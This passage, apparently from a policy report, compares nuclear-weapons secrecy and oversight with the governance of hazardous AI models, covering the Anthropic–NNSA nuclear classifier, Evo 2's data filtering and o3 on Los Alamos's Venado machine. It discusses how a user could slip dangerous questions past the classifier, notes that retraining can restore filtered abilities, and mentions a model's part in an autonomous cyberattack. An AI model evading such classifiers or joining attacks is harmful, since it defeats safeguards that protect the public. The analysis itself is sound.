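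JASON's dependence on its sponsors became clearer in 2019. That spring the Pentagon ended the contract through which the panel worked for the whole government, saying it no longer needed as many studies. NNSA took over and kept the panel going, but JASON's survival now depended on a contract with the agency whose weapons work it reviews most closely.

The panel's findings are the stronger evidence about its independence, because reviewers who merely served NNSA would be unlikely to have produced the 2006 and 2009 reports. The critics have the stronger case on publication. For more than four months in 2026, NNSA had an unclassified summary that Congress had paid for, but the public could not read it. It came out after an organization with lawyers and press contacts complained. Cleared outsiders can therefore correct an agency's judgement while telling the public very little, so public scrutiny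 requires a right to publish as well as access.

### A nuclear classifier with unpublished criteria

NNSA has also helped to check an AI system. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and NNSA had built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. Anthropic didn't know which questions would alarm a weapons designer, so NNSA gave it a list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to write hundreds of test prompts. Anthropic reported that in early tests the classifier was 96 percent accurate, catching 94.8 percent of the worrying prompts and raising no false alarms.

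If the classifier's errors are independent, that detection rate gives someone who asks ten dangerous questions about a 41 percent chance of getting at least one past it, but the same person is almost certain to set it off at least once. The classifier would therefore be very good for spotting suspicious users but poor as the only barrier between a weapons builder and an answer.

These figures also come from prompts that Anthropic invented. A person trying to avoid detection might split a question into innocent parts or disguise it as a problem in some other field, and would not use the company's wording. NNSA and Anthropic have not published their list of warning signs. They have a good reason to withhold it, because a weapons builder could learn from it which questions matter and how to avoid asking them openly. But without the list or the prompts, nobody else can repeat the test or judge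 whether it was hard.

The public can verify that the partnership exists and that Anthropic claims a certain score for the classifier. NNSA's involvement makes the claim more credible, since the agency knows the subject and has no obvious interest in missing dangerous questions. But NNSA helped build the classifier, so its involvement is not strictly outside scrutiny. A panel like JASON could write its own secret prompts from NNSA's list, run the classifier on them and publish the result. The criteria would stay secret, but the public would have a score from people who had no part in the work.

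### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed itself to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

Evaluators embedded in an AI company could see much more than JASON does. The panel hears prepared briefings, mostly over a summer. An embedded evaluator could watch a model in training, read the internal records of its failures and talk to engineers who disagreed with their managers. But she might also grow close to her coworkers, as a retired designer on a review panel may be close to his former colleagues.

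For now, the public can verify only that the two companies made the promise. Later it will be able to see whether evaluators arrive, who they are and what they publish. The value of their reports will depend largely on who selects and pays them, and on whether the company can delay or edit what they write. NNSA's handling of the plutonium summary is a good reason to settle that last point before an evaluator has an unwelcome finding to publish.

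A scientific predictor's answers could be tested by experiment, whereas the weapons laboratories can't explode a W76 to see who was right about its case. An evaluator could ask a predictor how an alloy will behave, have an independent laboratory make and test the alloy, and publish the prediction and the result without revealing the model's weights. Researchers outside Google DeepMind have compared the molecular structures predicted by its AlphaFold 3 model with experimental results. This works only when the question is safe to publish. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model can design a better toxin has to keep the question, the answer and the experiment secret, and the public would again have to rely on her summary.

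## University centers and open software: the unclassified half of the program

The weapons program also gets help from people without clearances by giving them problems that contain no secrets. NNSA pays universities to simulate rockets and exploding stars, its programmers publish much of the software that the weapons codes are built on, and Livermore runs a smaller copy of El Capitan for open research. The developer of a hazardous scientific predictor could divide its work similarly, releasing a model trained without the most dangerous data and isolating one trained with it.

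### Rockets, fires and exploding stars

In 1997 the program began paying five universities to simulate complicated physical events. *Introduction to PSAAP IV* (Etim, 2023) lists their subjects: sudden shocks to materials at Caltech, turbulence at Stanford, rockets at Illinois, accidental fires and explosions at Utah, and thermonuclear flashes on stars at Chicago.

All of these have something in common with weapons work. In a stellar explosion, nuclear fuel burns while hot gas moves at great speed, and a program has to keep its calculations of the two consistent even though they run on very different timescales. A Chicago student who has never seen a warhead drawing could find a better way to do this that a weapons designer might want, and she could publish it. Astronomers elsewhere have used Chicago's program, FLASH, in their own research.

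The program is now in its fifth phase, under the name Predictive Science Academic Alliance Program (PSAAP).

| Years | Centers | New emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2008 | 5 | Large simulations of several physical processes at once |
| 2008–2013 | 5 | Verification, validation and measuring uncertainty |
| 2014–2020 | 6 | Extremely large computers |
| 2020–2025 | 9 | Smaller centers with a single research topic |
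| 2025–2030 | 9 | AI and machine learning |

The centers' funding is modest by the standards of weapons computing. In the 2014 phase, NNSA gave each center $1.6 million or $3.2 million a year. NNSA (2025) set the current five-year limits at $17.5 million for each of five large centers and $5 million for each of four small ones. All nine together can cost at most $107.5 million, less than a fifth of the price of El Capitan. A center at Oregon State studies how electronics withstand radiation, and another at Michigan studies chemical reactions set off by shocks.

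The centers run their codes on unclassified machines, with advice from laboratory computing staff. Other laboratory staff review each center every year. Every NNSA-funded graduate student must spend ten consecutive weeks at one of the three weapons laboratories, which lets the student and the laboratory find out whether they would like to work together.

In the year to September 2022, the program supported 93 graduate students and 38 postdoctoral researchers, and journals accepted 60 of their papers. The laboratories and other NNSA sites hired five people from the centers that year. They had hired 53 since 2014, or about six a year, which is useful but small for laboratories that employ tens of thousands of people.

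The methods the laboratories have gained from the centers are harder to count than papers and hires. Etim invited universities to propose new ways of quantifying margins and uncertainties, the approach the laboratories use to assess warheads. A professor could develop a method by studying a rocket engine, and Livermore could apply it to a primary without telling her the result. The claim that the centers have greatly improved weapons simulation comes mainly from the officials who fund them.

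NNSA also chooses subjects for its own benefit. Its list of unwanted topics for the current phase includes climate, infectious diseases and protein dynamics. An AI host that wanted outside biologists to improve its methods would have to fund its own program.

### Public layers beneath a secret code

A weapons code has several layers, and most of the lower ones do not need to contain anything about weapons. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's MARBL, for example, simulates experiments driven by explosives, magnets or lasers. The laboratory describes it as a combination of separate packages for physics, mathematics and computer science, built partly to support work on the stockpile. Several of those packages are public.

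MFEM, the mathematical one, handles the mesh. The simplest simulations store one value for each cell, but a finite-element program like MFEM describes how a quantity varies within the cell. It writes a temperature or pressure $u$ as a sum of simple fixed shapes $\phi_i$:

$$u(x)\approx\sum_i u_i\,\phi_i(x)$$

The computer has to find the numbers $u_i$. MFEM supplies the shapes and the methods for finding the numbers, and both are the same whether $u$ is the temperature of an engine block or the pressure inside a primary. The secrets are in what the weapons designer adds, such as the dimensions of the parts and how their materials behave under extreme conditions. According to LLNL's *MFEM*, the library grew out of a research project started in 2009, and the laboratory released the first version publicly soon afterwards. Several of Livermore's mission codes now use it.

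RAJA, another public library, lets programmers write a calculation once and run it on different makes of processor. Umpire manages the computer's memory, and Flux decides which job runs on which part of the machine. Spack installs the other packages that a code needs. A large code may depend on a hundred of them, each of which works only with certain versions of the others, and Spack finds a compatible combination and builds it. The Exascale Computing Project, a joint effort by the Energy Department's laboratories, says that NNSA supports such software because it matters both to national security programs and to the wider community. The laboratories' version of Linux also has outside users, and Auten and Epperly mention NASA.

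Outsiders can check these layers thoroughly. A mathematician can run MFEM on a problem whose exact answer she knows, using finer and finer meshes, and see how fast the error shrinks. With a third-order method, halving the width of the cells should cut the error to about an eighth, so if the error only halves, something is wrong. An engineer who simulates bone implants might find the same fault by accident. Once someone has corrected the public version, Livermore can send the correction to its secret machines over the one-way link. MARBL's programmers have contributed many of their own improvements back to MFEM and RAJA.

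Outside use of the open software mostly verifies the mathematics. Outsiders can't validate a simulation of a whole weapon without the secret test records, and they may miss faults that appear only under conditions they never simulate. A saboteur could also hide a malicious change in a public software library, so the laboratories have to examine the code they copy.

The upper layers still cause trouble, because the manufacturers' engineers usually can't see the classified code. In *The road to El Capitan and El Dorado*, Sandia Lab News describes how programmers preparing weapons codes for the new machine had to explain complicated faults in writing to engineers they had never met. From November 2022, laboratory staff and the manufacturers' engineers worked side by side at four hackathons a year, each lasting several days. Those at Sandia drew more than 50 developers. The hackathons worked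 well, but an open project would not have had the problem they addressed.

The secret part is also smaller now than an outsider might expect. In 2025 Los Alamos published *HARD*, a program that simulates moving matter and radiation together, which is necessary for modeling stellar explosions and laser fusion. Weapons designers need the same general physics, but the public program contains no guidance on designing a weapon.

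### A smaller twin and a field that came into the open

Tuolumne has the same processors and architecture as El Capitan, so a scientist can develop a program there and expect it to run on the classified machine. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives Tuolumne's peak speed as 288.9 petaflops, about a tenth of El Capitan's. It was still the tenth-fastest computer in the world in November 2024, and faster than Sierra, the laboratory's previous flagship.

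The 1,152 nodes of Tuolumne, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, serve weapons scientists' unclassified work, the laboratory's general research and a biology program. The laboratory planned to use it for research in areas including drug discovery, climate and astrophysics. Outside collaborators can buy time on the laboratory's shared research machines.

The government has sometimes moved a whole line of research into the open. One example is laser fusion, in which lasers compress a tiny capsule of hydrogen until its atoms fuse. Physicists hope to generate electricity this way, but the idea grew out of work on the hydrogen bomb. *Contributions to the Genesis and Progress of ICF*, a history by the Livermore physicist John Nuckolls, describes those origins and a first, partial declassification long before the Cold War ended. After that, Livermore still kept important experiments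 and models secret.

In December 1993 the Energy Department decided to release more of its laser fusion research as part of Secretary Hazel O'Leary's openness initiative. Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reports the department's explanation that researchers abroad were publishing work, much of which duplicated American results that were still secret. Secrecy was therefore preventing Livermore's scientists from discussing their research with foreign scientists who already knew much of it.

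In 1995, John Lindl of Livermore published a long review of laser fusion in an ordinary physics journal, covering how to shape the laser pulse and keep the capsule round as it collapses. Livermore was then planning the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser for the weapons program. The Los Angeles Times reported in October 1994 that the facility would also support a broad range of unclassified research.

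People outside the program could now follow the argument over whether the laser would work. The physicist Stephen Bodner objected that nobody had a feasible way to measure uneven heating during the strongest part of the pulse, so operators could not correct it. Livermore's designers relied partly on simulations, and in 1999 they expected to exceed the ignition threshold by a factor of two. The laser began experiments in 2009 and first achieved ignition in December 2022.

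Experiments showed that the simulations had been too optimistic, and the public learned of the results. It could never have learned this about the W76. But open criticism did not prevent the mistake, and the government built the laser anyway.

The openness ended in some places. In 1999, after allegations of Chinese spying at the laboratories, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson ordered changes to the rules on foreign visits, computer security and declassification, according to Harvard's Belfer Center.

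An AI host could adopt the reasoning behind the 1993 decision and review, perhaps every six months, whether other developers' public models can already do what its isolated model does. If they can, isolation is burdensome and adds little protection. The host would need to be sure of this before relaxing its rules, because it could tighten them again later but could not take back weights that people had already copied.

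### Recruits and partners

Keeping so much of the work in the open should help the laboratories attract people. Even so, the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) calls recruiting and keeping top talent perhaps the most significant challenge the laboratories face, at least in fields where they compete with the computing industry.

Pay is one reason the laboratories struggle to recruit computer scientists. The committee cited an Energy Department estimate that a strong new computer science graduate could get more than $300,000 a year in salary, bonus and stock from a large internet company. The supply of suitable people was also shrinking. Between 2010 and 2019, the share of US computer science doctorates in AI rose from 14.2 to 23 percent, while the share in scientific computing fell. A growing share of all computer science doctorates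 went to foreign students, whom the laboratories have trouble hiring.

The trouble also affects the open half of the program. The National Academies reported growing barriers to hiring, to visits by foreign nationals, and to international collaboration. A foreign specialist can improve MFEM from her own university but may find it hard to spend a summer with the people who use it.

The committee wanted NNSA to expand the university centers and a graduate fellowship in computational science, and to develop a strategy for attracting people from abroad. The fellowship requires 12 weeks at a national laboratory, and the Department of Energy counts more than 700 fellows and alumni since 1991. The committee thought the department could double the fellowship's size and still find excellent candidates.

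NNSA's choice of industry partners was also limited. One company had assembled all the US exascale machines, and the big cloud providers were designing advanced chips for their own use, which NNSA could not buy. The committee suggested closer partnerships with those providers, and NNSA's secret cloud with Amazon is a step toward that.

The host of an isolated AI model would have a harder time recruiting than the weapons laboratories do. The laboratories can offer physicists work they can't do anywhere else, whereas a specialist in large AI models can do very similar work at a company, for more money and without waiting months for a clearance. Unclassified research would at least let the host's staff publish and keep up with their field.

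### Evo 2 and the viruses it did not learn from

Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA, comes closest to the open half of such an arrangement. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, developed it with the chip company NVIDIA. They trained it to predict the next letter in DNA sequences, using 9.3 trillion letters from more than 128,000 genomes. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025) reports that the model could distinguish harmless from harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, with over 90 percent accuracy.

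Arc released Evo 2's weights, code and training data. Before training, it had removed viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the data. When testers asked the model for such viruses, they got only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary, says the exclusion also made the model worse at predictions about human viruses.

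Leaving these viruses out of the training data has little effect on a geneticist studying breast cancer, but it removes much of what a vaccine researcher would want from the model. The exclusion therefore most affects the people whose work is closest to the hazard, including those who defend against it. In an arrangement with open and closed halves, they would use a closed model trained on the missing viruses, but Arc's release provides only the open half.

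Arc did not train a second Evo 2 on the complete data, so it is hard to tell exactly what the exclusion changed. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with smaller protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins, and tested them on proteins that were not in the training data.

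In one test, the model has to guess missing building blocks of a protein. If it gives the correct block a probability $p_i$ in each of $n$ cases, its error is

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

For models with 650 million weights, leaving viruses out of the training data raised the error on viral proteins by roughly 0.4, which means the filtered model typically gave the right answer about a third less probability. The error on other proteins changed by less than 0.01 at every model size, so the exclusion did little harm to the rest of biology.

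The loss on viral proteins also grew with model size. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to release large models, because the gap between the open and closed versions should widen as both improve. But the largest filtered model still predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins better than the smallest did, and the improvement was 36 percent of what the unfiltered models gained, with a range from 13 to 60 percent. Even so, larger models probably learned something about viruses from non-viral proteins.

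The effect was also uneven, with retroviruses accounting for most of the loss and some other families showing almost none. An average score could therefore make an exclusion look effective when it had barely reduced the model's abilities with the viruses that worried the developer. Maiwald and colleagues also found that further training can restore the excluded abilities, so exclusion alone does not make an open model permanently safe.

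### Grading data by hazard

A developer that wants to divide its data into open and restricted sets needs criteria for sorting it. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data at a 2025 meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues then proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026).

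Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers the general make-up of viruses that infect complex organisms, which is roughly what Arc removed from Evo 2. Levels 2 and 3 cover measurements of the behavior of dangerous animal and human viruses, and level 4 covers changes that make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous. The rules would apply to new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public, and officials would lift them for a disease causing a serious outbreak.

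For the highest levels, the proposal calls for trusted research environments. Approved scientists would bring their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and could take out only results that someone had checked. If they trained a model on the most hazardous data, its weights would have to stay inside. This is close to the arrangement at Livermore, though health researchers in England and Wales already use such environments, without a Q clearance, to study patient records.

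At present developers decide for themselves. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who helped write the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks, so some developers make their best guess. The developers of *Protein Set Transformer*, an openly published model trained on viruses, assessed its risk themselves. They judged it to be low, partly because only 0.2 percent of those viruses infect humans, and they may well be right.

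### What a developer cannot name in advance

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the levels assume a model learns dangerous abilities mainly from data about the same dangers. They point out that some models already use a virus's genetic sequence to predict how well it will thrive, without laboratory measurements of its behaviour. If models can generalize that far from ordinary sequences, the levels would need revision. The partial improvement in Maiwald and colleagues' filtered models is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

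Weapons programmers have an easier task than AI developers. They can decide before writing any code which files will describe a warhead, and using MFEM to simulate engines does not add a warhead design to it, however many people do so. The boundary between classified and unclassified work has moved over the years, as it did for laser fusion, and someone might combine public programs in a way officials had not foreseen. But an expert can read a program and its input files and see what they contain. Nobody can yet read a model's weights that way, so a developer has to train the model and then test it for abilities it was not supposed to have.

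Outside testing is also less informative for models than for software. A university can test the same MFEM code that runs on El Capitan. But if a developer trains one model with the hazardous data and another without it, their weights will differ throughout, so an error that outsiders find in the open model may be absent from the closed one, and the closed one may have errors of its own. More of the outsiders' findings would still apply under designs such as FlexOlmo, which add separate modules to an unchanged public model, but people authorized to use the combined system would still need to test it.

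Controls on the finished model don't require tracing an ability to its source. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) contrasts the data levels with a proposal from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, to grade access to biological AI tools by each tool's risk. Even if nobody could explain why a model was dangerous, its developer could still restrict who used it. But the developer would have to discover the danger before publishing the weights. For a model meant to be open, that leaves only the time between the end of training and release.

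## OpenAI's o3 on the Venado supercomputer

Arc published Evo 2's weights for anyone to run, whereas OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models private and lets people use the models through online services. But in May 2025 OpenAI gave Los Alamos a copy of o3, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. The laboratory runs o3 on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. It is the only publicly known case of a leading company's reasoning model running on a classified machine at a weapons laboratory.

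### The agreement of January 2025

OpenAI announced the agreement on January 30, 2025, at a meeting in Washington with members of Congress and representatives of the Trump administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). OpenAI and Microsoft would put o1 or another o-series model on Venado, and researchers at all three weapons laboratories would share it. OpenAI and Los Alamos had already worked together on the risk of AI models helping someone make a biological weapon.

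OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) listed mostly civilian uses, including basic physics, energy, treating disease and protecting the power grid. On the same day, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would move Venado to a classified network. OpenAI did not mention the move, so a biologist who read only the company's announcement might have expected to be able to use the model.

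OpenAI discussed nuclear security separately. It called this use "highly consequential" and promised "careful and selective review of use cases", along with advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. It did not explain who would review the use cases or whether it could refuse one that the laboratory wanted.

The cleared researchers could help with a problem that Livermore has with its suppliers, whose engineers often can't see the secret code that broke their software. A cleared researcher who knows o3 well can read a secret conversation in which the model went wrong, though anything she sends to her colleagues at OpenAI would still have to pass a classification review. She also works for the company whose model she is judging, so her assessment wouldn't be independent.

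### Locked cases and an uncertain date

The fullest account of the installation is Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating published in April 2026 after visiting Los Alamos that January. He reports that OpenAI's representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and o3's weights in locked metal briefcases.

The guards were there because even a very large model fits on a small drive that is easy to steal. Carrying the weights by hand also kept them off any network between the company and the laboratory. OpenAI had its own reasons to protect the weights, since a thief could run o3 without paying and remove its guardrails.

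Sources disagree about when Venado left the open network. Keating gives August 2025, but Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) had already described the move on May 8. In it, Mark Chadwick, who ran the laboratory's simulation and computing work, said the move "happened quickly" because AI was advancing so fast. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 after moving to a classified network "earlier this year".

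The laboratory's statements from the time are better evidence, and they make it more likely that the move itself happened in May or soon afterwards. Venado may have become ready for classified work in August. El Capitan took six months to go from its move to being ready for such work.

The date Venado left the open network affects how long scientists could use o3 on it for unclassified research. By Keating's dates, they had about three months. If Venado moved in May, they had very little time or none, because o3's weights were only just arriving.

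### What the laboratories use it for

Venado has 2,560 of NVIDIA's Grace Hopper superchips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. It also has 920 superchips without GPUs. Keating puts its speed at around 10 exaflops. He must be referring to the less precise arithmetic that AI models use, because the figure would otherwise make Venado several times as fast as El Capitan, and he ranks it only 22nd in the world.

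Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia type questions to o3 from their desktop computers. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory said that Venado's work would include research on plutonium ageing and on guardrails against biological threats. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Vox he hoped AI tools might help to find an explosive that does not go off when dropped, or one made without toxic chemicals.

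A physicist studying old plutonium might ask o3 to write a program that compares measurements from different decades, look for a mistake in a derivation, or suggest which sample to test next. She would still need a weapons code to calculate how the aged metal behaves inside a primary. She could check much of o3's help by running the program or repeating the derivation, but a bad suggestion about which sample to test would be harder to notice.

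Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, said that demand was overwhelming from the start. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," he told Vox. His surprise is some evidence that demand was unusually high, because he has long experience of what scientists ask of a new computer. He gave no figures for users, hours saved or mistakes. Scientists can't open an ordinary chatbot at a classified terminal, so demand might have been high even for a mediocre model. To measure o3's value, the laboratory could give similar tasks to staff with and without it and have experts grade the results blind. It has not published such a comparison, and officials did not let Keating put questions to the model.

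It is also unclear how much secret material o3 can read. Keating writes that o3 now has access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear data. But Grider showed him a robotic tape library with data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it off any accessible network, so o3 evidently can't reach everything. OpenAI and Los Alamos did not mention training o3 on secret documents in their announcements. The three laboratories later trained Chandler, the model they built from Meta's public weights, on such documents.

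Venado may also be running something closer to an agent. NVIDIA says the machine runs URSA, Los Alamos software that helps scientists form hypotheses, plan experiments, run simulations and analyse the results. The company does not name the AI model behind URSA. Such software would run a model like o3 in a loop, turning it from a predictor into an agent, and Los Alamos would have to restrict which programs the agent could start and which files it could open on the classified network.

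### The open research that lost its machine

Venado was used for unclassified science for roughly its first year, from April 2024. Los Alamos National Laboratory credits it with advances in materials, disease treatment and the resilience of the power grid. One team used it for a large model that predicts how a material will fracture and how long it will take to fail, and reported promising early results. The laboratory quotes a team member who hoped to extend the approach to other sciences. The model is closer to a scientific predictor than o3 is, and the team did this work on the open network.

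The laboratory also shared its machines with outsiders. Jason Pruet, who then directed its National Security AI Office, described partnerships with the University of California, the University of Michigan and many others in *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025). He said that Venado had about 2,500 GPUs, while a typical university might have 50 or 100. A calculation that used all of Venado's GPUs for a day would take such a university 25 to 50 days, even if its chips were equally fast. No outside group is likely to have had the whole machine, but a tenth of it would still have been 250 GPUs.

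Pruet wanted to expand this access. The interview appeared on March 31, 2025, less than six weeks before Los Alamos described Venado's move to the classified network. According to Keating, the move cut off a number of ongoing research projects. He does not name or count them, so the loss is hard to measure, and some teams may have found other computers.

These projects had to stop because they needed the same chips as the classified work, not because they were dangerous. A machine on a classified network could not serve both. The laboratory says it had always planned the move, but it made the move before an unclassified replacement was ready. Livermore avoided much of this trouble by running Tuolumne, its smaller unclassified machine, alongside El Capitan.

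Keating says the interrupted research is one big reason for two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced them in October 2025, with HPE as the main contractor and NVIDIA supplying the chips. Mission will be used only for classified work and will replace Crossroads, an older supercomputer for weapons work. Vision will have similar AI capabilities and will be open to unclassified research in fields such as materials, energy and medicine. HPE (2025) described the pair as part of a $370 million Energy Department investment, but the laboratory warned that the project still depended on future funding.

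Neither Mission nor Vision is in full operation yet. In August 2025, Los Alamos said it planned a new AI machine for basic research in 2026, and in October it expected Mission and Vision in 2027. Keating wrote that both would start in the summer of 2026, but on July 16, 2026, NNSA (2026) gave 2027 and 2028 for their full deployment, without saying which year applied to which machine. NVIDIA gives 2027 for both.

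The first part of Mission, called Starlight, is due at Los Alamos later in 2026, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026). A third machine, Veritas, will arrive alongside Mission and Vision and support research projects that the laboratory chooses itself.

Assuming Venado left the open network in May 2025, researchers who do unclassified work will wait 20 months for a comparable machine if Vision starts work in January 2027. They will wait more than three and a half years if it starts at the end of 2028.

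### The cost of a frozen copy

OpenAI can replace the model behind ChatGPT without its users doing anything, but the copy of o3 on Venado stays the same until someone brings in a replacement. Los Alamos does not appear to have announced a successor. Keating, who visited eight months after the weights arrived, named no other model. The laboratory might have replaced o3 since then without saying so, perhaps by a second delivery under guard.

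Los Alamos announced its copy of o3 on August 28, 2025, calling it OpenAI's latest reasoning model, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the progress of AI, combines the results of many tests into one capability index. It puts o3, from April 2025, at 147.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at 167. A copy of o3 that nobody replaced would therefore trail by about 20 points after 17 months. That makes the yearly rate of progress

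$$g=\frac{167-147.1}{17}\times 12\approx 14\text{ points}$$

A host can reduce the gap by replacing the model regularly. Suppose that the best models keep improving at this rate, that installing one takes $d$ years from its release, and that the host installs a new one every $T$ years. Each copy is then $d$ years old when it enters service and $d+T$ years old when it leaves, so the average gap is

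$$\bar{L}=g\left(d+\frac{T}{2}\right)$$

OpenAI delivered o3 about one month after its release, and Los Alamos announced about four months after the release that the model was running on the classified network. The average gaps for those two delays would be:

| New model installed | One month to install | Four months to install |
|---|---|---|
| Every 6 months | 5 points | 8 points |
| Every year | 8 points | 12 points |
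| Every two years | 15 points | 19 points |

A host that installs one new model a year and takes one month to do it does as well as a host that installs two a year and takes four months for each. Faster security approval could therefore save a host the expense of frequent replacements.

These figures don't measure how much worse o3 is at a physicist's own work. An index built from general tests may rise by 20 points while answers about plutonium barely improve, or the reverse. A physicist may also gain more from an old model that can read her classified files than from a new one that can't.

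Newer models were available for less secret work. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported on August 4, 2026, that government workers could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through a version of ChatGPT that had passed the federal security review for cloud services. If Venado still had o3, an official drafting an unclassified memo could use a more capable OpenAI model than a weapons scientist could use on Venado. *SandiaAI chat* (Sandia National Laboratories) describes a separate copy of ChatGPT that Sandia had set up in Microsoft's cloud for sensitive unclassified questions, where updating a model is much easier than when it has to be delivered in a briefcase.

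Freezing a model has advantages. Scientists can repeat last year's work with the same model and compare the results, and they learn the mistakes it tends to make. Waiting to adopt a new model also gives other people time to find its faults. One of the GPT-5.6 models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack weeks before Kelley reported that they were available to the government. A weapons laboratory might reasonably wait a few months before giving such a model access to its network.

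Eventually a host may need new hardware as well. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the GPUs in Mission and Vision should each have more than 12 times the AI performance of those in Venado. A model designed for the newer chips might run slowly on the old ones or not fit on them. Keating writes that supercomputers at Los Alamos used to last five or six years on average and now last three to five. The laboratory can buy a new computer but depends on OpenAI to make the company's next model. Aric Hagberg, who leads the laboratory's computational sciences division, said that for the first time on a large scale it was "not in a leadership role".

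Freezing a hazardous model would also limit how long isolating it is useful. If the model were 10 points ahead of every public model when its developer isolated it, and public models kept gaining 14 points a year, they would catch up in less than nine months. Isolation might stay useful for longer than that, because a particular dangerous ability might spread more slowly than the index rises, and public models usually have filters. But a host that kept the same copy for two years could end up guarding a model less capable than public ones.

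### A public model on a secret network

Venado's isolation keeps the laboratories' information secret. A physicist can give o3 a secret measurement without sending it to OpenAI's servers, where the company or an intruder might read it. Los Alamos did not isolate Venado to protect the world from o3. The public could use the model at the same time through OpenAI's ordinary service, and someone who wanted its help with a weapon could ask for it there.

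The guards and locked cases did protect the weights, which the public never received. But OpenAI still had its own copies on the machines that served its customers. If the company had a 5 percent chance of losing them to a thief in a given year and Los Alamos had a 0.1 percent chance, the chance of at least one theft would be

$$1-(1-0.05)(1-0.001)\approx 5.1\%$$

The percentages are invented, but for any such figures a second copy adds a little risk, however well the laboratory guards it. An isolated copy makes the weights safer only if it replaces the copies elsewhere.

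Venado's copy of o3 might be more dangerous than the public one because it may answer questions about weapons that OpenAI trains its public models to refuse. Weapons scientists may need those answers, but OpenAI and Los Alamos did not say in their announcements whether the laboratory's copy refuses the same questions. If it doesn't, Venado's isolation also keeps a less restricted version of o3 away from outsiders, although the laboratory has never given that as a reason for the isolation.

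The staff Keating met did not see the model as a threat. Bob Webster, the laboratory's deputy director for weapons, dismissed comparisons with Skynet, the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the AI office, said he didn't think he had ever discussed the chance of an AI catastrophe with colleagues. Their lack of concern is understandable, because millions of people could already use the model. Pruet was more worried in March 2025, when he told Dickman that many respected people saw enormous risks to humanity in AI and that managing them might require new international agreements. A laboratory hosting a model that might attack the laboratory's network would need staff who expected trouble and watched for it.

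Fairchild also told Vox that nuclear secrecy is hard to copy for AI. In the early days of nuclear energy, only a handful of people understood the subject, and governments could tightly control uranium and plutonium. With AI, he said, "everybody knows what's going on", and much of the work is open source.

To protect the world from a hazardous model, a host would need to hold the only copies. OpenAI would have to train the model on disconnected machines, or delete every copy on its connected ones, and then give up selling access to it. The laboratory might still pay for the model, but OpenAI would lose its other customers and most of the records it uses to learn how its models fail. When OpenAI sent o3 to Los Alamos, it continued to sell access to the model elsewhere and kept those customers and records.

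## AlphaFold 3: what restricted access did to a scientific model

AlphaFold 3 is a better example of a scientific predictor than o3, because it makes predictions about molecules and takes no actions. Google DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. For six months after its announcement in May 2024, outsiders could use it only through a website. The companies restricted access to protect a business, not to contain a dangerous model, so the episode is weak evidence about whether isolation prevents harm. It is more useful for studying what scientists lose when they can't fully use a model and how long rivals take to build an equal.

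### What the model predicts

Proteins, DNA and drugs work by fitting together, and AlphaFold 3 predicts how they fit. A user enters the sequences of the proteins, DNA or RNA and the structure of any smaller molecules, and the model predicts the position of each atom in the combined structure. It starts from random positions and removes the randomness step by step. Each random starting point, called a seed, gives a different prediction, so users often run several seeds and keep the prediction with the model's highest confidence score.

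A drug chemist mainly wants to know where a small molecule, or ligand, will sit on a protein. To score a prediction, testers line up the predicted protein with the real one and measure how far the ligand's $n$ atoms are from their true positions. If the model puts atom $i$ at $x_i$ and experiment puts it at $y_i$, the error is

$$\text{RMSD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-y_i\rVert^2}$$

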